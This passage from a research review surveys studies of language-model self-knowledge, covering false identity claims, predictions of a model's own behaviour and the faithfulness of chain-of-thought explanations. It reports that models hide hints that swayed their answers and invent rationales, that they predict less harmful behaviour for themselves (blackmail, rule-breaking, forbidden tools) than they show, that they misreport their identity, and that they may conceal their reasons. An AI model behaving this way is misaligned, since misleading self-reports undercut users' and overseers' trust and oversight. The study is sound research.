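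Seo and colleagues then tested both predictors on topics absent from their training. The question-only score fell to 0.58 and the internal-state score to 0.70. The advantage from reading the internal state roughly doubled, from 0.06 to about 0.13. So Llama's internal state does contain some information about what Llama can answer, even if earlier studies overstated how much.

Subtracting one score from the other is a rough method, since it assumes that the two sources of information add up, and a larger encoder might get more out of the question. The study also used a separate program to read Llama's state, so it doesn't show that Llama could report the same information in words. But the problem it identifies also applies to stated confidence. A model that reports low confidence on obscure topics may be judging the question much as an outsider would. That can still prevent fabrications on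 familiar kinds of question, but it is less useful when the topics change.

### Recorded facts about the model

Developers' documents show who made a model and which version it is, but companies often keep the size of their commercial models secret, and some don't publish the date their training data ends. Şenol and colleagues needed that date to choose questions about recent events, but the exact date for DeepSeek-V4 isn't public, so they used a late estimate to be safe. If a model gives a precise date or size that its developer has never published, an outside scorer can't tell whether the answer is right.

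In early results from *Me, Myself, and AI*, the large set of questions about a model's identity and situation, all 16 models did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was still far below the human baseline on certain tasks. General knowledge only partly predicted the scores. Chat models did better than the same models without assistant training, but not on tests of general knowledge. Assistant training seems to add facts about the model without adding facts about the world, so accuracy about one is a poor guide to accuracy about the other.

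Many of those questions have fixed answers that a developer could train a model to give. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tried to get past such training. They expected models to handle a direct question about who made them well, so they wrote 12 prompts that hide the question in a story, an unrelated task or a picture. If a model avoided the question, a second model generated up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. A judge model then recorded whether the tested model had given its true identity, claimed a false one in the first person, given a false one with a hedge or in a role, or revealed nothing.

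Across 16 models, the share of conversations with a false first-person claim ranged from 0% to 82%. GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast were close to zero. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest share, and another 14% of its conversations contained a false identity that was hedged or part of a role. Correct answers and refusals made up the remaining 4%, so its fabrication rate must be between 82% and 85%. This is much higher than any rate in the AA-Omniscience table above, but the conditions were very different because models in AA-Omniscience are told to hold back when unsure, while Krishna and Jain pressed them for an answer in follow-ups.

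The share of false first-person claims also fell between versions, from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest stronger identity training as a possible reason. They suspect that the errors arise partly from distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, and the new model may copy the other's name. Chatbot conversations in ordinary web text could have the same effect, and the test can't distinguish the two causes.

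Developers may also train models to deny things about themselves. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) looked for such denials in 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model was first asked which creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment. It then responded to the prompt and filled in a survey about what its thinking had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and having experiences in 18.0%.

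Some models changed their response between the two stages. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations but denied experience in 85%. These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because a system could reliably choose some things over others without experiencing anything. DeTure argues that developers train models to make these denials and that this teaches them to misreport their own states. The study used conversations, not training records, so the role of training is an inference, though a plausible one for the Qwen 3.5 family, whose models issued denials in 82% to 95% of conversations at both stages.

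Nobody knows whether models have experiences, so DeTure's percentages are not fabrication rates. "I have no experiences" is as specific a claim as "I enjoyed writing that." The closest thing to abstaining is expressing doubt, but models hedged in only 1.4% of conversations when asked about preferences and 6.2% when asked about experience. The survey's introduction cited research on introspection in language models, which may have encouraged some models to describe experiences.

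### Telling a memorised answer from a disclaimer or an abstention

A model can avoid a false self-report by repeating a correct answer from its training, by giving a standard disclaimer, or by noticing that it lacks the information. Counting false statements gives all three the same score, even though they lead to different behaviour on the next question.

A memorised answer may work only for the wording used in training. If a model correctly names its developer when asked directly but names another company inside a story, it has learned the answer but doesn't apply it consistently. Krishna and Jain's prompts test for this. Their headline rates don't show whether a newer model improved by stating its identity correctly or by refusing to discuss it, because either would lower the share of false claims.

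Abstention in the full sense depends on whether the model has the information, while a disclaimer such as "As an AI, I can't know why I said that" does not. Supplying the missing information can help tell them apart. When Şenol and colleagues restored the blacked-out text in their documents, nearly all the models answered almost perfectly, so they hadn't declined simply because they couldn't read the documents or extract an answer. A researcher could test questions about the model itself in the same way, by adding the developer's documentation to the prompt. A model that had been abstaining should now give its version or training cutoff date, while one that had been repeating a disclaimer might continue to do so. This wouldn't work for questions about experience, because there is no document to add.

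### Where the two kinds of test can be compared

The fairest comparison would use the same question to test knowledge of self and knowledge of the world. "Which company developed Kimi-K2.6?" is a self question for Kimi-K2.6 and a world question for Claude. If several similar models each answered questions about themselves and all the others, differences in the difficulty of the facts would roughly balance out. Training on set answers would still bias the results, since developers teach a model its own name and maker far more carefully than those of its competitors. The comparison would work better for facts that developers publish but are less likely to train models to recite, such as the maximum length of text a model can process.

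| Self question | Nearest world question | Main obstacle to a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which company developed you? | Which company developed another model? | Developers train the answer |
| When does your training data end? | When does another model's training data end? | Some developers don't publish the date |
| How sure are you of this answer? | The factual question itself | Confidence can be scored only over many answers |
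| Is this question beyond your ability? | Is this question itself flawed? | The two sets of questions differ in difficulty |
| Do you have experiences? | None | There is no answer key |

Training a model to give set answers about its own abilities is harder, because those abilities depend on the task and change with every version. Tasks such as SELF-ACCURACY rely on this difficulty by having a model answer questions about its own accuracy.

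The closest existing comparison concerns whether a question is beyond a model's ability. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions. A model could answer, make a claim about the question (that it was ambiguous or lacked information), or make a claim about itself (that the question was sound but beyond its ability). Ren and colleagues gave each kind of claim an F1 score out of 100, which combines how many of the relevant cases a model identified with how often it was right when it used that label.

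On questions that required factual knowledge, all 18 models were better at spotting flawed questions than at recognising their own limits. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for flawed questions and 29 for its own limits, and Qwen3-8B scored 70 and 4. Claude Sonnet 4 had the smallest gap, with 74 and 67. On mathematics, the reverse was true for six of the models. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 60 for flawed questions and 90 for its own limits.

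These results support the view that models have more trouble with claims about themselves, but only for factual knowledge, and the comparison is uneven. The flawed questions came from different datasets than the sound ones. A model's score for recognising its own limits counted only the sound questions it had failed to answer correctly, so each model was scored on a different set. A model could also score badly without fabricating an answer, by reporting that a sound question was flawed. Ren and colleagues think this happened with Qwen3-235B on mathematics. The version that answers without extended reasoning scored 85 for recognising its own limits, while the version trained to reason at length scored 0. They suggest that training for strong reasoning leads a model to assume it can solve every sound question, so when it fails, it reports that the question is missing something.

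## Predictions of one's own behaviour, compared with what the model does

When a model reports that a problem is beyond its ability, it is predicting its own behaviour. Users ask for many other such predictions, like whether a chatbot would give in if they disagreed with it. Researchers can check these predictions by running the model, but a correct prediction doesn't by itself show that the model has privileged access to its own workings. Most chatbots would refuse to help with a burglary, for example, so someone who had never used the model could guess that it would refuse too.

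### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They gave a model a prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They fine-tuned (further trained) the model on examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same examples. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model predicted it. Because both had the same data, Binder and colleagues attributed the difference to privileged access. The models also kept predicting themselves accurately after the researchers deliberately changed the models' behaviour. But the method failed on more complex tasks and on tasks unlike those in the training.

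*Me, Myself, and π* reports a similar advantage in models given no special training. The researchers gave a range of models four tasks and had them answer without writing out any reasoning first. In one task, a model predicted a particular word of its reply, such as the seventh. In another, it predicted which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. The other two tasks were to identify which of five wordings of a question had led to one of its replies, and to recover a secret word from clues it had written itself. On average, models did better on these tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks (p = 0.021, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time).

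In the dilemma task, GPT-5.2's predictions matched the choices it made after reasoning much more closely than its immediate choices did. The predictions therefore weren't just its first reaction.

But the comparison with other models is easier to pass than Binder and colleagues' test, because the other models weren't trained on the behaviour they were predicting. A model can also guess its own seventh word by starting to compose the reply, which gives it an advantage over a model with a different vocabulary. When a model recovers a word from clues it wrote, it shows that it can interpret its own writing, which isn't the same as making a true statement about itself.

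Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) used a stricter comparison in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where the probabilities a model gives to sentences directly measure what it has learned. If a model gives "the keys are" a higher probability than "the keys is", it has learned something about agreement. They then asked the models in words about the same sentences. The models answered well, but each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, so the answers did not reveal anything specific to the model giving them.

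The evidence for privileged access seems to depend on which other model is used for comparison. Models from another family predict a model's behaviour less well than the model itself does, but a closely related model can do about as well.

### Describing a learned tendency

Most people who ask a chatbot what it would do want to know its general tendencies rather than the details of one reply. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned some models on examples of risky economic decisions and others on examples of insecure computer code, then asked the models to describe their own tendencies. None of the examples described the behaviour in words, but the models still reported it, and one trained to write insecure code stated that its code was insecure.

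These reports were true, and the models couldn't have copied them from the fine-tuning data. Some models could also tell whether they had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, but by default they couldn't say what the trigger was.

It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary behaviour. Every training example pushed the model in the same direction, so the tendency was unusually strong and simple. The training might also have made the model more likely to write like a risk-taker in general, including when it describes itself. Its description would then be another effect of the training rather than a report based on its decisions. A tendency that developers never aimed for, such as giving in to users more often about law than about physics, is a harder test.

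### Nine behaviours and twelve models

*Strangers to Themselves* tests tendencies of this kind. The researchers used nine evaluations of behaviour, which cover:

- bias in decisions about people of different ages, races and sexes
- accuracy in 57 academic subjects
- giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees
- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
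- breaking an airline's rules while working as its customer service agent
- handing an airline customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die in staged office scenarios

The tests covered six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each leading model was tested both with reasoning switched on and with it off, which makes twelve entries in total.

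Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of giving in to users, the conditions are academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each one. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 would mean that they didn't help to tell which subjects were worse. A model that gave the same prediction for every condition scored 0, as Llama-3.3-70B did on this test by predicting a rate of 0% for every subject.

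The table shows the average correlations, grouped by the information behind each prediction.

| Information available | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
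| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | A simple average, with no questions asked | +0.53 |

When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about their own behaviour were almost useless. These predictions improved when the prompt contained the exact test items, but predictions about AI agents in general also improved and were at least as good, so asking about the model itself did not help. The best predictor was the average behaviour of the other models, which requires testing those models but no self-report.

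### How much a perfect predictor could achieve

Low correlations can also come from noisy measurements. Suppose a model gives in on 20% of history questions and 25% of law questions in the long run. With only 20 questions per subject, chance could easily reverse the order and make a correct prediction look wrong.

The researchers therefore estimated a *noise ceiling*, the correlation that a perfect predictor would achieve given this noise. They used the observed rates to simulate repeated measurements, then calculated the correlation between pairs of simulated results. The ceiling is the square root of that correlation. If the pairs correlate at 0.64, for example, the ceiling is 0.8. They left out cases where the ceiling was below about 0.71. In the remaining cases, the typical self-prediction based on the exact items reached only 27% of its ceiling, so noise explains little of the failure.

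A model also can't show much knowledge of itself if all models behave alike. After allowing for noise, the researchers found that only about 4% of the variation in accuracy between academic subjects was specific to a particular model. The same subjects were hard for nearly all of them. For breaking the airline's rules, the figure was about 97%, so there was much more for a model to know about itself. Yet even when models were given the opening of each conversation, their self-predictions correlated with their behaviour at only +0.11. The test is imperfect, since it had only seven conditions and required a model to forecast a long conversation from its first few lines.

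### Whose behaviour the answers describe

The figure of +0.35 for other models' answers is partly a result of averaging, which removes some of the random error in each model's predictions, so it doesn't show that a typical other model is a better judge. For a fairer comparison, the researchers scored each model's predictions about itself against its own behaviour and against every other model's. The predictions correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of the others, a very small *self-advantage* of +0.02. If a model's answers drew on information about itself, they should have fitted its own behaviour much better than other models'.

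The same thing happened when models had a record of past behaviour. Six models each read their own record and those of the other five, then predicted the missing rates. They did no better with their own record (+0.24) than with another model's (+0.25).

One analysis leaves room for some self-knowledge. After the researchers removed what the other models' average behaviour could predict, self-predictions based on the exact items still had a correlation of +0.12 with what was left. This seems more likely to come from reading the test items carefully than from information about the model itself, since asking about AI agents in general worked just as well.

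When the researchers repeated the questions, each model gave much the same predictions, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.95. Asking a chatbot the same question again is therefore a poor way to check whether its account of itself is true. The small and medium-sized models' predictions also matched one another more closely than they matched the models' own behaviour. In the test of demographic bias, their self-reports correlated with each other at +0.74 on average, but with the reporting model's behaviour at only +0.35.

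This pattern supports the view that models fill out their self-reports with plausible claims drawn from text about people and other chatbots. The researchers suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from such text and present it in the first person, whether or not it fits them.

Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for the leading models' self-reports was 0.02 higher than for the smaller models'. The uncertainty range is −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

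### The flattering shift

Asking models about themselves did have one consistent effect, which was to make their predictions more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower on average than their predictions for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they could see the exact test items. When a high rate was to the model's credit, as in the test of academic knowledge, models predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves.

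Part of the explanation is that the two questions seem to prompt different kinds of answer. When asked what it would do, a model tends to state a rule, such as "I would not", and answer 0%. When asked about AI agents in general, it tends to estimate a frequency. In one experiment with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly 0. Changing only the subject of the final question lowered the share to 49%.

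Describing the behaviour in more detail could make this worse. One Gemini model predicted on average that it would choose the high-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time. When the prompt explicitly described this as picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction dropped to 0%.

A flattering answer is not always less accurate, though. In that same test, models' initial predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, the average size of the error was 25 points for the model itself and 27 for AI agents in general, but the predictions about the model itself were more consistently too low. For someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot with a sensitive task, underestimating harmful behaviour is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

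The correlations also leave out some cases where a flat denial ("I would never do that") was correct, as far as the test could show. GPT-5.5 never used the forbidden tool in any of the test conditions, and neither did Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched on. The researchers excluded these cases because a correlation can't be calculated when behaviour doesn't vary. They couldn't rule out that the models avoided the tool because they recognised a test.

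The false denials could also be lies rather than fabrications. The researchers tried a technique from opinion surveys in which a model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, so it never has to admit to a particular one. This revealed no hidden knowledge, which suggests that the models had no accurate information to conceal. But the researchers acknowledge that their tests can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

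### Why one answer may be easier than a tendency

The results of Binder and colleagues and of *Strangers to Themselves* are compatible if predicting one answer and describing a tendency are different abilities. When a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain much of what will determine its reply, so training could teach it to report a property of that reply. But no single prompt produces activations that contain how often the model gives in to users across many conversations. To report that rate, the model would have to run through many possible conversations or have learned the rate as a fact.

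The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, but one of their results supports it. Training in the style of Binder and colleagues greatly improved predictions of single answers but hardly changed predictions of tendencies. If they are right, a chatbot could predict its next answer fairly reliably and still make things up about how it usually behaves.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Questions about how a small change to the prompt would affect an answer fall somewhere between the two. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on nine tasks, several of them about such changes. The examples came from existing tests of maths, programming, safety and social bias.

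One of their examples is a school maths problem. Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so Alex weighs 498 pounds and together they weigh 623. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer. The researchers then added a note in brackets giving Alex's recorded weight in this dataset as 497 pounds. GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 trials, and Gemini did so in all 10.

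In a separate conversation, the researchers showed each model both versions of the problem and asked whether its final answers would differ. Both models answered no. GPT-5.5 explained that the note conflicted with the stated relationship and that it would still use the relationship. Gemini gave a similar reason. When solving the problem, both models had also noticed the conflict, but they usually concluded that the note should override the calculation.

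Claude Opus 4.7 also said its answer wouldn't change, for much the same reason. Its prediction was correct, since it switched to 622 in only 3 of 10 trials. All three models gave the same sensible account of how to treat a contradictory note, but only Opus 4.7 usually behaved that way, and a user could not have identified it from the explanation alone.

Claude Opus 4.7 made similar mistakes in two programming examples. In the first, the researchers asked it to introduce three variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_". Claude predicted that it would leave the variables unused and write no loops, but it wrote a loop in all five trials, compared with two of five without the instruction. In the second, Claude gave a 92% probability that its code would call at least one of a set of built-in functions, but it did so in only one of five trials. Claude had mentioned the alternative that it usually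 chose, but dismissed it as rare.

### How to read the skill scores

A model can get many of these questions right without any information about itself. If edits change its answer in only 5% of cases, it can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared each model with a dummy predictor, which uses the model's overall results but ignores the individual question. The dummy always gives the more common answer on yes-or-no tasks and the average rate on tasks that ask for a probability. A model's *skill* is its score minus the dummy's score, so zero means its self-reports were no better than the dummy's predictions.

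DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models, at +0.147 out of a theoretical maximum of +1. This figure probably overstates what models know about themselves, because the dummy scores zero by definition on the two tasks that require a written text, so any success on them counts as skill. The results for three small open models show how much difference this makes.

| Task | What the model has to do | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
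|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP-DECISION | Say whether an edit would change its answer | −0.11 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| FLIP-RATE | Say how likely an edit is to change its answer | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| SELF-ACCURACY | Say how likely it is to answer correctly | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| CONFIDENCE-RECALL | Recall the confidence it gave earlier | −0.26 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| PERTURBATION-CHOICE | Pick the edit most likely to change its answer | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
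| COMPONENT-ATTRIBUTION | Pick the part of the prompt that matters most | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| FEATURE-RATE | Say how likely its reply is to have a certain feature | −0.12 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| OUTPUT-PREDICTION | Write out the reply it would give | +0.17 | +0.49 | +0.34 |
| EDIT-PROPOSAL | Write an edit that would change its answer | +0.49 | +0.57 | +0.57 |

Qwen3-8B has an average skill of +0.11 over all nine tasks, but this falls to −0.01 without the two writing tasks. GPT-OSS-20B falls from +0.08 to −0.03, and Llama-3.1-8B from −0.01 to −0.10. On the remaining seven tasks, which have a meaningful baseline, these models did slightly worse on average than a rule that ignores the question.

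EDIT-PROPOSAL also has an easy solution that requires little self-knowledge. In a similar exercise during training, GPT-OSS-20B had to edit a question about how many artworks appeared in a society's first annual exhibition. It changed "first" to "second", which would change almost anyone's answer.

Some of the negative scores come from formatting errors rather than false beliefs. The models had to reply in a fixed format, and any reply the scoring program couldn't read received the worst possible score. Small models often made such errors. Larger models made fewer, but their scores were still far from perfect, and general ability was a poor guide to the ranking. On FLIP-DECISION, some small and medium-sized models showed more skill than several of the leading ones.

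Zeng and colleagues do not claim that success on their benchmark requires privileged access. They tested how well trained models predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could, but Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

SELF-ACCURACY is the task most closely tied to knowledge of the world. To estimate its chance of solving a maths problem, a model needs some indication of whether it can work out a fact that doesn't depend on the model. Tasks such as FLIP-DECISION and FEATURE-RATE mostly concern the model's own habits. The benchmark applies all three to the same models, with examples from the same sources, so their scores come closer than most evidence to comparing a model's knowledge of itself with its knowledge of the world.

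Zeng and colleagues report average scores, before subtracting the dummy's score, for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also repeated each task with a change to the information in the prompt.

| Task | Usual prompt | Changed prompt | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF-ACCURACY | 0.789 | 0.759 | The prompt no longer showed the correct answer |
| FLIP-DECISION | 0.756 | 0.764 | The prompt always showed the model's earlier answer |
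| FEATURE-RATE | 0.767 | 0.770 | The prompt included a hint about the subject area |

The models seem slightly better at judging their accuracy than at predicting their habits, but only when the SELF-ACCURACY prompt contains the correct answer, as it usually does. A model that has read that the answer is 623 only has to judge whether it would say 623, not whether it can solve the problem without help. When the researchers hid the answer, the score fell to 0.759, between the usual scores for the other two tasks.

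The raw scores also have different baselines. FLIP-DECISION is a yes-or-no question, so a model that guessed at random would score about 0.5. SELF-ACCURACY and FEATURE-RATE ask for a probability, and the score is 1 minus the square of the error. A model that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 0.5, so it would score at least 0.75. Scores of 0.759 and 0.767 are barely above that.

Some constant answers also score better than 50%. Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right and always predicts 90%. Its error is 0.1 nine times out of ten and 0.9 the rest of the time, so its average score is 1 − (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.91. A very capable model that scores 0.789 on SELF-ACCURACY could therefore be doing much worse than if it always predicted its average accuracy.

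Skill scores correct for these differences, and they are available for the three small models. All three had a higher skill score on SELF-ACCURACY than on FLIP-RATE, which uses the same scoring formula, and two also scored higher on it than on FEATURE-RATE. This slightly supports the idea that models predict their accuracy better than their habits. But their skill scores on SELF-ACCURACY were close to zero, even though they were given the correct answer.

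Even with better baselines, this wouldn't compare claims about the world with claims about the model, because a stated chance of success is also a claim about the model. The safety examples don't even involve a factual question, because the model has to predict whether it will handle a request appropriately.

None of the tasks measures abstention either. A model can express doubt by giving a probability of 50%, but this is scored as a forecast. If it replies that it can't know how it would behave and gives no number, the program can't read the answer and scores it 0, the same as the most confident wrong prediction. *Strangers to Themselves* has a similar limitation because its prompts require a single percentage and nothing else. Neither study can therefore supply a fabrication rate.

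## Explanations of reasons, tested by planting the cause

Running a model again can show whether it predicted its own behaviour correctly, but not whether it gave the true reason for an answer. If a chatbot says it recommended a drug for having the fewest side effects, it will probably recommend the same drug next time, whether or not side effects influenced the choice. Researchers therefore plant a cause. They add something to the question that should not affect the answer, check that it does, and see whether the explanation mentions it.

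### People who gave the wrong reasons

Psychologists used this design on people long before anyone used it on language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers suggested it.

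The researchers found the position effect by accident, while trying to influence people with the smell of the garments. In another experiment, they planted the cause deliberately. Students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

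People also credited causes that had no effect. Some students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* that included a description of a baby's messy crib, and others read it without the description. The two groups found the passage equally moving, yet 86% of those who had read the description thought it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the description predicted that it would have increased the impact for them too.

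Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from a general theory about what causes what, rather than by observing their own thinking, so their answers are right only when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Philosophers still dispute how widely this holds. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about. The study also can't show which shoppers gave a wrong reason, because about a quarter would have picked the right-hand pair by chance. With a language model, researchers can ask the same question with and without the planted cause.

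### Hints in the prompt

Turpin and colleagues brought the design to language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, the team added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* to the degree that the stated reason matches what produced the answer.

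In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated a certain option, or made-up metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, with the answer and a note that the model could decide whether to use it.

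Tests of this kind count only the questions where the hint changes the model's answer, because a model that would have chosen the hinted option anyway has no influence to report. In one example, Claude chose D without a hint and C after the researchers added metadata pointing to C. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

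Models sometimes change their answers for reasons other than the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change as small as removing a comma can alter a model's answer, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option in 20% of cases, but would have switched to it in 2% after any trivial edit. Then the hint would not have caused one in ten of the counted switches, and the model would be right not to mention it in those cases. That is too few to explain why Claude left out the hint three times in four.

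Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. So the low figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 don't describe reasoning models in general.

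The figures also depend on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their final answers. But a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning, and a keyword search also counts mentions that dismiss the hint. Whatever the explanation, someone who reads only the final answer usually sees no mention of the hint.

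### Silence and invention

Citing a reason that had no bearing on the choice is fabrication, but only leaving out the hint isn't. The 25% and 39% figures don't separate the two, because they measure how often models mentioned the hint, not what models wrote when they left it out.

Chen and colleagues do describe fabricated reasons in a second experiment. They trained models in settings that rewarded choosing the hinted option even though it was wrong. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Anthropic adds, without giving a number, that the models "often constructed fake rationales" for the wrong answers. In its example, the model is asked which of four things increases cancer risk, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument that fish does increase the risk. The argument is medically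 false, and it also misrepresents the model if a reader takes it as the model's reason for choosing fish.

Reading an argument can't prove that the model invented it after the fact. Researchers at Anthropic got closer to proof by tracing the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a hard maths problem with an incorrect hint about the answer, and found that it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to it. The written steps still looked like a derivation.

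Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete and still describe other steps that mattered. A transformer's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. To test their argument, they took chains of thought that hadn't mentioned the hint and replaced them with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

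They also had three small models answer each question 128 times. If a model leaves out the hint because it reports selectively, some of these attempts should mention it. When the hint came from a professor, Google's Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, more attempts made little difference.

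The 90% figure is possible even if each explanation rarely mentions the hint. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A user normally reads only one explanation, which would leave out the hint 87% of the time. The experiment does support the view that much of this silence is omission, at least for hints from a person, but it doesn't show how often the explanations that omitted the hint also contained something false.

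### Asking the model why

A chain of thought is working text that readers often treat as an account of the model's reasons. It isn't strictly a self-report, because nobody has asked the model a question about itself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models such questions. They had three models list, for example, the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and Albert Einstein almost always appeared. The researchers then began the model's chain of thought with a reason to leave him out and let the model continue.

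Some planted reasons were mild, for example that pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name. Others were extreme, for example that the model hated humans, including Einstein. After the model produced its list, the researchers asked why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. They used 50 lists and ran the test 100 times for each model and type of reason.

| Model | Left the item out (extreme reason) | Disclosed the extreme reason | Left the item out (mild reason) | Disclosed the mild reason |
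|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 5% | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92% | 18% | 93% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 1% | 86% | 14% |

Hao and colleagues found that when the models didn't disclose the planted reason, they typically gave another one, such as that Einstein would have overshadowed other scientists or that the list was meant to cover a range of fields. These are specific false answers to a direct question about the model's reasons, so they are the clearest evidence of fabrication in any of the planted-cause studies.

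The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low. They seem to cover all 100 attempts for each list, including those where the planted reason failed and the model still included the item, so it had no omission to explain. If all 35 disclosures for the mild reason came from the 56 attempts where it worked, R1's rate for those attempts would be about 63% instead of 35%. The correction makes little difference to the rates for the extreme reasons or for the Qwen models.

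Lack of access to the cause can't explain all the failures either. At least one reply described the planted text in detail, including that it was in a private section the user couldn't read. Qwen3-235B disclosed 71% of the mild reasons but only 18% of the extreme ones. Both were in the same place, so it could probably have reported more of the extreme ones. Chatbot training discourages statements such as "I hate humans", so some of these replies may be closer to concealment than to fabrication. Hao and colleagues also found that patterns associated with deception and with flattering the user were strongly active while the models gave their false explanations. That fits concealment, though such patterns are a rough guide to what a model is doing.

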